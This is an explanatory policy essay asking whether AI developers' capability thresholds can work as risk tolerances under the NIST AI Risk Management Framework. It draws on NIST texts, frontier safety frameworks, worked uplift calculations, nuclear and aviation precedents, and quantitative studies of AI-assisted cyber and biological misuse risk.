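# Can AI developers' capability thresholds serve as risk tolerances under the NIST AI RMF?

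## Risk tolerance and capability thresholds

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 in January 2023. In it, NIST asks each organization to set its own risk tolerance, which is its readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and to check its AI systems against that tolerance.

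The companies that develop the most capable AI models publish policies, called frameworks, for managing severe risks from those models. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It describes what a model can do, while a risk tolerance specifies how much harm, and at what likelihood, an organization will accept. A developer that wants to follow the AI RMF needs a risk tolerance but typically has only capability thresholds, so it matters whether a threshold can serve as a tolerance.

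### Risk and tolerance in NIST's text

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant for every sector and every use of AI. It defines risk as a composite of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. Those consequences include harm to individuals, communities, society, the environment and the planet, as well as the organization's own losses.

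The word "composite" does not specify how probability and magnitude combine. They are usually multiplied, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $10,000. Few organizations would treat these risks alike, since they could absorb the first loss but might not survive the second. Because a single combined figure hides the size of the possible loss, a usable tolerance for severe harms has to specify both the harm and its likelihood.

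NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web edition of the AI RMF's opening chapter, ties risk tolerance to an organization and its objectives rather than to a limit set by society. It mentions the level of risk that society would accept only to note that this level, like the organization's own, depends heavily on context and use. Laws, industry norms and policy makers may influence a tolerance, and NIST expects tolerances to differ between organizations and change over time.

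The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under the framework, organizations should first follow any existing regulations and guidelines for their sector or profession. For example, OCC (2026), a supervisory document for US bank examiners, includes illustrative risk tiers for banks' uses of AI. Where no established guidelines exist, organizations should "define reasonable risk tolerance". Developers of general-purpose models were in that position in January 2023. NIST does not explain what would make a tolerance reasonable, or to whom it should seem reasonable.

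The same passage says that, so long as the difficulties of specifying a tolerance remain unresolved, there may be settings where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". This is hard to reconcile with the instruction to define a reasonable tolerance. An organization that cannot work out a tolerance could read the passage to mean that it must produce one anyway, or that the AI RMF does not fit its case. The most capable models seem a plausible example of a case the AI RMF does not fit, because the harms that worry people most have little or no track record from which to estimate a frequency. NIST's own list of measurement problems supports this view. It includes the lack of consensus on robust methods for measuring AI risk, the chance that people will game or oversimplify a metric, and the gap between laboratory results and risks in real use.

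Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST notes that the inability to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low, so a developer cannot take the absence of an estimate as reassurance. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some incidents and failures will happen whatever an organization does. The standard must therefore be some level of risk above zero, whether or not anyone has written it down.

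### Which parts of the AI RMF depend on a tolerance

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) consists of four functions. "Govern" covers policies and accountability, "map" covers a system's context and possible impacts, "measure" covers testing and analysis, and "manage" covers what the organization does about the results. Each function has numbered subcategories that briefly describe outcomes. An organization may choose among these rather than treat them as a checklist, but several presuppose a risk tolerance.

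Map 1.5, the source for the rest, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." It appears among the subcategories on context, next to those on the organization's mission and the system's business value, which suggests that NIST expects organizations to set their tolerances before they have test results. The order matters because an organization that sees the results first can set its tolerance to fit them. NIST also expects users to know enough by the end of the map function to make an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. A developer that has not set a tolerance can still make that decision, but it cannot show what standard it applied.

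Under Govern 1.3, an organization should have processes to determine "the needed level of risk management activities based on the organization's risk tolerance". For example, a company choosing between two weeks and three months of testing before a release would decide based on how much risk it will bear, because a low tolerance requires more evidence. Without a risk tolerance, the company has no basis under Govern 1.3 for judging when testing is sufficient, and it will tend to decide based on its release schedule or budget.

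Measure 2.6 is the most demanding. Under it, an organization should demonstrate that a system is safe to deploy and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, which for an AI model include refusals of dangerous requests, monitoring of use, limits on access and protection of the model weights (the files that someone could steal and use to run the model). Suppose a developer estimates that, with all safeguards in place, its model adds a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than a thousand people. The model would pass against a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, but it would exceed a tolerance of 1 in a million by a factor of twenty. Without a tolerance, the developer cannot determine whether the model passes, however good the estimate is. Another subcategory, Map 5.1, calls for documenting the likelihood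 and magnitude of each impact, but this provides only the risk estimate, not the tolerance.

Two other subcategories briefly mention risk tolerance. Map 3.2 calls for an organization to examine the costs of errors and malfunctions in connection with its tolerance. Measure 1.3 provides for consulting outside experts and affected communities on assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company's tolerance therefore partly determines whether it consults people outside the company, and a company without one can decide this as it likes.

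The four subcategories of Manage 1 never use the word "tolerance", but two of them are hard to apply without one. Under Manage 1.2, an organization ranks risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. It can do this without a tolerance because a ranking only compares risks with one another. It can also document residual risks without one, as Manage 1.4 requires. But under Manage 1.1 it must determine whether "development or deployment should proceed", and under Manage 1.3 it may respond to a high-priority risk by "accepting" it, as well as by mitigating, transferring or avoiding it. Proceeding or accepting a risk means judging that the remaining risk is small enough. Without a tolerance, the organization has a record of the risks and a decision, but no stated reason that connects them.

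Weighing costs against benefits does not fill this gap, although the Playbook, NIST's online companion of suggested actions, gives the approach some support. Under Manage 1.1, NIST's *Manage* describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice. A developer could coherently decide this way for each model without ever committing to a fixed line, but Map 1.5 and Measure 2.6 both require a tolerance that exists apart from the particular decision. Weighing also allows the acceptable risk to rise with the expected benefit, and with catastrophic misuse the company would receive much of the benefit while strangers bore most of the harm.

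The AI RMF is slightly inconsistent in how it defines residual risk, which is very important to Measure 2.6. The chapter on framing risk uses the definition from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management, in which residual risk is whatever remains after treatment. Manage 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which some readers could take to exclude a risk that safeguards have reduced but not removed. The first definition clearly includes such a risk, so it is more useful for AI models, whose safeguards are rarely complete.

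NIST does set one limit itself. Development and deployment should cease in a safe manner when an AI system presents unacceptable levels of risk, such as when significant harms are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". They should not resume until the organization can manage the risks sufficiently. This is probably the most relevant part of the AI RMF for developers of the most capable models, but it is hard to apply because it does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be. Risk includes probability, so on a literal reading any chance of catastrophe above zero means that a catastrophic risk is present, and every developer whose own framework treats catastrophic misuse as a real possibility would have to stop. On a looser reading, a catastrophic risk is "present" only above some level, so developers would still need a risk tolerance that NIST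 does not provide. The condition for resuming is also unclear, because NIST does not define sufficient management.

### The revision, and a draft on enterprise risk

The 2023 text may soon change. NIST originally expected a formal review, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028, but its main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, already states that version 1.0 "is being revised". As of October 2026 NIST appears not to have released a new version, and it will update the Playbook only after it does. One known reason for the revision is the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Those deletions would not supply a level of acceptable risk or a method for finding one, though the revision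 may go further than the notice indicates.

A change in terminology has made NIST's recent publications harder to follow. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In NIST's documents from the autumn of 2026, the term therefore means AI in general, not machines that surpass human abilities. The AI RMF has kept its name for now, including on NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last edited on September 30, 2026.

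Risk tolerance has a more prominent place in another NIST document, the draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), which lists both "risk appetite" and "risk tolerance" among its keywords. The draft, which NIST opened for comment from October 22 to December 7, 2026, offers guidance on managing technology risks, including those from AI, across a whole enterprise (NIST, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026). Risk appetite, the broader term, refers to the kinds and amounts of risk that an enterprise is willing to take on in pursuit of its goals, and risk tolerances give it more specific limits.

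NIST's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2023), now under revision, states that no response to a risk should occur until those responsible understand what level of risk is acceptable. Leadership's statements of risk appetite and tolerance inform that understanding, and the publication includes examples of these statements and a procedure for adjusting them based on results. Under this approach, an organization that has not set a tolerance is not ready to respond to its risks. The AI RMF is less strict and accepts that a tolerance may not have been set.

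The enterprise guidance would still not meet the needs of a frontier model developer, because it defines risk in terms of the enterprise's own objectives. It borrows the White House Office of Management and Budget's definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". The 2026 draft likewise promotes stating risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. Under this approach, a company would count an attack that killed a thousand strangers as lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. Those losses can be far smaller than the harm, so a company that based its tolerance on them alone might accept more risk than the people exposed to it would. The guidance is still a good model for the form of a tolerance, which is a written statement that leadership makes in advance and can revise, but it is a poor basis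 for deciding what that statement should contain.

### Capability thresholds as if-then rules

AI developers instead wrote conditional rules about what their models can do. For example, a rule might say that if tests show a model can guide a person with no scientific training through making a dangerous pathogen, the company will not release the model until it has safeguards that reliably keep such a person from getting that help. The "if" half is the capability threshold, and it needs a test for whether a model has reached it. The "then" half is a commitment to act.

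Capability thresholds are attractive because a company can test its model in its own laboratory before release and prepare safeguards well before the model reaches the threshold. The company does not need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed without a model, or how many would succeed only with the model's help, but a risk tolerance requires that kind of information. Getting from a capability to a level of risk takes a risk model, which is a step-by-step account, with or without numbers, of how the capability leads to harm. An alternative approach is to set risk thresholds, which state directly how likely a given harm may be before the risk is too high.

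AI developers began adopting capability thresholds in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, promoted the idea under the name "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published the first one in September. Ahead of its AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and suggested rules of this kind. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

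Later that month, the practice came close to being an industry norm. At the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East had voluntarily agreed to. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Companies also agreed to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, check whether a model had crossed or was approaching one, and state what they would do if it had. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

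Signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. Such a threshold is a risk tolerance, but signatories did not have to express it as a level of risk. They could define it by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment setting, among other factors. Most developers chose capabilities, so when governments asked what level of risk would be intolerable, the typical reply was a list of things a model might be able to do. That reply may be adequate if the company can explain why the listed ability, with the promised safeguards, corresponds to the most risk it will accept. Otherwise, the company can use the threshold to decide when to pay more attention, but the threshold does not settle how much risk is acceptable.

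### Five questions for any threshold

A capability threshold can serve as a risk tolerance to the extent that it, or the framework around it, answers five questions.

1. Which harm? A tolerance has to name the event it is about, with some indication of scale, such as an attack that kills more than a thousand people. "Misuse in biology" is a subject area and could cover anything from a failed experiment to a pandemic.

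2. How likely is too likely? The answer may be a number, and then it needs a period or a unit, such as per year or per model. It may also be a verbal level, provided that two people who apply it to the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict.

3. Does the company count the risk before or after safeguards? The same model can be far over a limit without its safeguards and well under it with them. A threshold that refers only to the bare ability of the model leaves the residual risk open.

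4. Against what baseline? Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds to a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse a decision. If a competitor already offers a model with the same dangerous ability, a new model may add almost nothing to the danger that exists. Compared with a world in which the new model does not exist and neither do its rivals, it may add a great deal.

5. What decision follows, and who may waive it? Crossing the line might lead to a halt in training, a delay in release, stronger safeguards or just a further review. If the chief executive can set the result aside, or if the rule lapses when a competitor moves ahead, the real tolerance is higher than the written one.

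The first three questions follow from NIST's definitions. The AI RMF defines risk in terms of consequence and probability, which gives the first two, and Measure 2.6 compares the tolerance with residual risk, which gives the third. The other two have less support in the text. NIST discusses a "human baseline" only as a measurement problem for systems that assist or replace people in a task. It expects executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk (Govern 2.3) but does not say whether they may override a tolerance they have set. The case for these two questions is practical, because a tolerance exists to decide whether a company goes ahead, and it cannot do so while the baseline is unsettled or while someone may quietly disregard the result.

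The pathogen rule above meets these criteria only moderately well. It indicates a kind of harm but not its scale, and it specifies a decision to withhold release but not who could waive it. It mentions safeguards, but uses the word "reliably" where it should state a level of residual risk. It also gives no baseline and no likelihood. Whether a measured ability can make up for the missing likelihood depends on how much is known about the steps between the ability and the harm.

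## When a capability can stand for a level of risk

A measured capability can stand for a level of risk once someone has estimated the harm likely to follow from it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a developer could do this. The paper treats NIST's "risk tolerance" as another name for a risk threshold, so its proposal is directly relevant to the AI RMF.

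The paper argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm itself, whereas a capability that sounds dangerous may prove harmless in practice. Capability thresholds are easier to apply, because a developer can test what a model does far more reliably than it can estimate deaths or economic losses. The paper therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and make most decisions by the capability thresholds. It also considers regulators, rather than companies, the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

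### Direct and indirect use

Most industries that have risk thresholds use them directly. A company estimates the risk of an activity and compares the estimate with a limit it set in advance. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates the risk again, going ahead once the result is under the limit. For an AI developer, the activity might be a large training run or the release of a model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding the limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of automatically ruling out the activity.

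With indirect use, the company estimates risk earlier, when it writes its rules. It chooses a limit, such as a maximum increase in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. It then builds a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could contribute to such an attack, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would pass the limit. The company also uses the risk model to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit, and commits to applying them to any model that reaches the threshold. When a new model arrives, staff can test its abilities without estimating the risk from scratch.

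A capability threshold that a company sets in this way has a known relation to a risk tolerance. A threshold based on judgment alone may still be sensible, but nobody can tell what level of risk it corresponds to. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that developers mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defenses. Thresholds could also be too lax if attackers are more numerous or more skilled than the developer assumed. Developers have generally not published derivations that would show what level of risk their thresholds correspond to.

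Risk thresholds keep a company from fitting its tolerance to its results, and they also make it possible to compare different dangers. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, shows whether a company is stricter about one danger than another. Capability thresholds alone cannot show this, because skill at hacking and skill at troubleshooting virology experiments have no shared scale.

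A limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy to do when estimates rest on expert judgment. Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors. They also suggest asking different assessors about different stages of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, so that it is harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate.

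Because the estimates are so uncertain, the authors want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold that it estimates allows more risk than its limit, either because the capability is very beneficial or because it distrusts the estimate. This caution is reasonable given the quality of estimates in 2024, but it weakens the connection that indirect use is meant to create. A company that knowingly keeps a capability threshold its best estimate places above the limit is no longer treating that limit as its risk tolerance.

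### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that criminals or terrorists attempt a certain kind of attack 50 times a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Without safeguards, a developer's new model would raise the chance of success to 1% per attempt, and the expected number to 0.5 a year, or one every two years. The developer's tolerance is at most 0.1 extra successes a year.

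The calculation needs only one formula:

extra successes per year = attempts per year × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

With 50 attempts a year, a tolerance of 0.1 added successes a year allows the success rate to rise by 0.1 ÷ 50, or 0.2 percentage points, to 0.3%. The developer should set its capability threshold at the level that would produce that rate. The new model would add 0.45 successes a year, so it is far above the threshold.

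If the developer adds safeguards that remove 90% of the uplift (the increase in success rate that the model provides), the uplift falls from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09. The success rate with the model is then 0.19%, and the model adds 0.045 successes a year, which is within the tolerance. If the number of attempts then rises to 200 a year for reasons unrelated to the model, the same model with the same safeguards adds 0.18 successes a year and exceeds the tolerance.

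| Case | Attempts per year | Success rate with the model | Extra successes per year | Within the tolerance of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, no safeguards | 50 | 1% | 0.45 | No |
| Highest permitted rate | 50 | 0.3% | 0.10 | Yes, exactly at the limit |
| New model, safeguards remove 90% of uplift | 50 | 0.19% | 0.045 | Yes |
| Same model and safeguards, more attempts | 200 | 0.19% | 0.18 | No |

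The new model has the same underlying capability in every row where it appears, so a capability threshold sets a risk tolerance only under stated assumptions about attackers, access and safeguards. With 50 attempts a year, the safeguards have to remove about 78% of the uplift, and with 200 attempts, about 94%. If someone steals the weights and runs the model without safeguards, the thief and anyone the thief shares it with get the full uplift.

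The last row assumes that the 150 additional attempts would have happened without the model. If the model attracted those attackers, all of their successes would count toward the increase, which would be 0.38 − 0.05 = 0.33 a year. The example also assumes that no comparable model exists. If a rival's model had already raised the success rate to 0.9%, the new model would add only 0.05 successes a year even without safeguards, and it would pass.

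Koessler and colleagues recognize this difficulty with marginal risk. When a danger already exists, they generally prefer to measure how much a model increases it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they consider it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whether it should include only competitors' systems. If companies also counted models they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

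The result also depends on the period and the number of scenarios that the tolerance covers. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's business cycle, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. US rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced them with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which left the total about the same. A developer with separate thresholds for several kinds of misuse should likewise add up the risk they allow, since the total is larger than any one of them allows.

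### A proxy that regulators derived from a safety goal

Some other industries set numerical risk tolerances. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely may have a likelihood of at most one in a billion per flight-hour, according to a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document that Koessler and colleagues cite. Manufacturers can't confirm such a figure with test flights, because a billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components and the ways those failures could combine.

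British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between limits of this kind, regulators typically expect operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle known as "as low as reasonably practicable". This gives an operator a reason to improve safety even after it has met the upper limit, which a single threshold does not.

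The closest parallel to a capability threshold comes from US nuclear regulation. In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two safety goals for people near power plants. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant no more than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. Estimating deaths around a particular plant requires modeling weather, evacuation and radiation doses, so regulators often use a simpler quantity, the core damage frequency. This is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the reactor's fuel. The usual benchmark is one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

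Core damage is a condition of the reactor and need not kill anyone, but the benchmark can stand for the cancer goal because the commission's staff worked out how the two are related, including in a 2007 feasibility study. An American's yearly risk of dying of cancer is about 2 in 1,000, so the goal allows a plant to add about 2 in a million. The staff estimated that a severe accident with no effective containment would give a person living nearby about a 4 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Multiplying this by a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 gives a yearly risk of 4 in 10 million, a fifth of what the goal allows. For prompt deaths, regulators use a different proxy, the frequency of large early releases of radiation, with a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

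If a plant operator shows that its plant meets the benchmark, the regulator can therefore infer that the plant probably meets the goal on deaths. The inference holds for the water-cooled reactors the staff based it on. A reactor of a very different design would need a new derivation, because it could release more or less radiation after an accident or have no core that could melt in the usual sense.

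A capability threshold could stand for a level of risk in the same way that core damage does. The main difference is that whether a model's ability leads to deaths depends on people who can adapt, by choosing their targets, sharing ways around safeguards and switching models when one refuses to help. Core damage leads to deaths through physics, weather and evacuation, which don't adapt to defeat the containment. An AI developer would therefore have to check how it derived its threshold from a level of risk much more often than a nuclear regulator does.

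These industries also give limited guidance on where to set the limit. Many regulators accept a yearly risk of death to an individual of about one in a million. But for accidents that kill a thousand people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year across industries and jurisdictions, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. A developer setting a tolerance for mass-casualty events could therefore find a precedent for almost any figure in that range. It could instead infer a limit from the risks that people accept in everyday life, such as driving, or weigh costs against benefits. Weighing costs against benefits is hard for AI because many of the benefits, such as scientific advances, would not show up in company revenue.

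### The missing accident record

The most common objection to risk thresholds for AI is that nobody can estimate the risks well enough. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the most capable models, makes the industry's case in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators could set numerical limits because they had empirical data and understood how aircraft fail. There is little historical data on AI, which may fail in unprecedented ways and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between risk thresholds and thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

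The Frontier Model Forum describes capabilities as an indirect proxy for risk and does not claim that capability thresholds are equivalent to risk thresholds. It acknowledges that relying on capabilities alone may miss how people will use a system after its release. It also expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis for decisions if robust methods of estimating risk become available, so it supports capability thresholds mainly as an interim measure.

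Some participants raised the same objection at a session that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD's account of the session, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, says they noted that the most advanced AI systems are new, constantly changing and general-purpose, with limited data on past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

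This reply is partly right. An industry can estimate the likelihood of catastrophes without a long record of them if it has records of the smaller events that lead to them. Nuclear engineers, for example, could study the failure of pumps and valves without waiting for reactors to melt down. Whether this approach works for AI misuse depends on how much is known about the smaller events, such as how often attackers get into a company's network and how much a model helps them. Several studies in 2025 and 2026 published numerical estimates to try to find out.

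### Numbers for cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each for one type of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates the expected yearly economic damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. This is the formula from the worked example, with one factor split in two and another added for severity.

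To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divided each attack into stages, such as gaining access to a network, moving through it and doing the damage. They multiplied the probabilities of completing each stage, given that the attacker had completed the one before. They first estimated every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how each would change if attackers had a model of a given ability.

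That last step converts a capability into a level of risk. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), proposes doing this by asking experts to connect test results with the factors in the risk model. The cyber study used results from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, called Cybench and BountyBench. Each expert considered a particular task, assumed that a model could complete it and everything easier, and estimated, for example, how likely an attacker with that model would be to break into a small company's network. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They could revise their answers after a group discussion.

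This takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 sets of estimates for just one type of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight types, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. They then ran simulations that drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges, which produced a distribution of possible damage rather than one figure.

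In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected damage, sometimes by bringing in more attackers and sometimes by making each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently benefited more. A capability threshold based only on the difficulty of the attacks a model can carry out would miss an increase in the number of attacks.

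The estimates were very uncertain. For the ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed more about those quantities on harder benchmark tasks, where a developer would most likely want to place a threshold. In two risk models, the expected damage fell when attackers used AI. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their narrower ranges, which cut off the most damaging outcomes.

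Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and that seems right. Their study does show that a developer can write down each step between a benchmark score and a level of damage, so critics can identify the step they dispute. A capability threshold set by judgment relies on similar assumptions about attackers and damage, but outsiders cannot see them.

A second attempt, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), came closer to proposing a limit by looking for minimum thresholds that could apply to every developer. It also multiplied the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success, then adjusted the result for how the developer releases the model. Public access through a developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and publishing the weights can count as more because users can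 remove the safeguards.

The researchers measured ability on a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. No model released before 2026 completed the attack. Of two models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The researchers calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add roughly $68 billion a year to global cybercrime damage, from a baseline of about $500 billion a year. They compared this increase with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from California law's definition of catastrophic risk. To stay under that level, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. In their central case, use only within the company fell clearly below the reference level, while access for vetted customers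 could do so only if audits confirmed that the controls worked.

These results support the lesson of the worked example, since the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on who can use it. The dollar amounts are much less well supported. The researchers assumed the values for attackers, success rates and release conditions, and did not carry the uncertainty through to the final figure. The $500 billion baseline ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result changes in proportion to it. Even at the bottom of the range, public release would add about $14 billion, so it exceeds the reference level across the whole range. The calculation also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from common fraud and simple malware, about $18 billion would remain.

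The comparison with $1 billion is also questionable because the legal figure refers to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of attacks, most of them small. A thousand $1 million frauds do the same total damage as one $1 billion attack, but a society might reasonably tolerate one more than the other. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as an order of magnitude.

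The researchers' proposed threshold would require stronger safeguards once a model, using a fixed amount of computation at most, completes the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They justify the threshold by the change from no completions to some. It doesn't come from the damage calculation either, and they state that it would stand even if the damage figures changed. That makes it easier to defend and check, but the threshold marks a change in ability rather than the point at which risk becomes too high.

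Measuring the ability is also less exact than it appears. Two completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%, and models do better when they may use more computation, with no sign of a limit so far. Benchmarks also become too easy. Murray and colleagues put the best systems at 55% on Cybench in late 2025, and by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had excluded it because top scores had reached about 93%. Once most models can complete nearly every task, the score no longer distinguishes between levels of risk, and the developer has to redo the conversion for a harder test.

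### Why biology is harder

Cybercrime happens every day and leaves records, whereas successful biological attacks are extremely rare. Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical estimate. They divided an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, but did not estimate how many people attempt such attacks or how many would die.

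Their analysis does explain why a high test score may mean little. Most existing tests cover knowledge, such as how to plan an experiment or find out why it failed. Other stages of an attack depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. If an attacker must pass every stage and has a hypothetical 1% chance at one of them, perfect advice on the others cannot raise the overall chance above 1%. But some stages have alternative routes. A person who cannot synthesize a pathogen might get it from a laboratory collection or from nature, so a calculation that considers only one route will understate the risk.

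Another approach is to ask forecasters for the final figure directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if language models reached several stated capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, and participants also considered different safeguards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

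These forecasts have the form a tolerance needs, with a defined harm, a yearly likelihood, and an increase that experts attribute to a capability. A developer willing to accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly likelihood could conclude that, without further safeguards, the stated capabilities far exceed its tolerance. But the increase of 1.2 points refers to language models in general, so it does not show how much risk one company's model would add. It also summarizes opinions about an event with almost no precedents, and nobody can easily check whether a forecast of 1.5% was better than one of 0.5%.

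Experiments can narrow the disagreement. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that after seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak, and their forecasts moved closer together. They also expected that likelihood to double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. So the forecasters do not expect risk to rise in proportion to ability, and a developer that assumed it did would set its threshold in the wrong place.

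### What experts thought of the two kinds of threshold

Before most of these numbers existed, the OECD and researchers at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 379 people from government, business, academia and civil society were invited and 166 took part, in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question. A separate public consultation with open questions drew 45 participants.

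Respondents agreed that capability thresholds should indicate when a model needs additional safeguards (an average score of 1.21) and that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22). They gave weaker support to the indirect use of risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend. The statement that risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds averaged 0.56, and a similar statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds averaged 0.54.

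Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree with the second of these statements (0.70), while those in the private sector were close to neutral (−0.08). The private-sector group had only about 25 people, and the survey results don't explain the difference. People in companies may know how hard the derivation would be, or they may be concerned that a derived threshold would leave a company less freedom to move it. But private-sector respondents were also less worried than others that the limitations of model tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (0.67 against 1.46), so they may simply have had more confidence in capability thresholds as they were.

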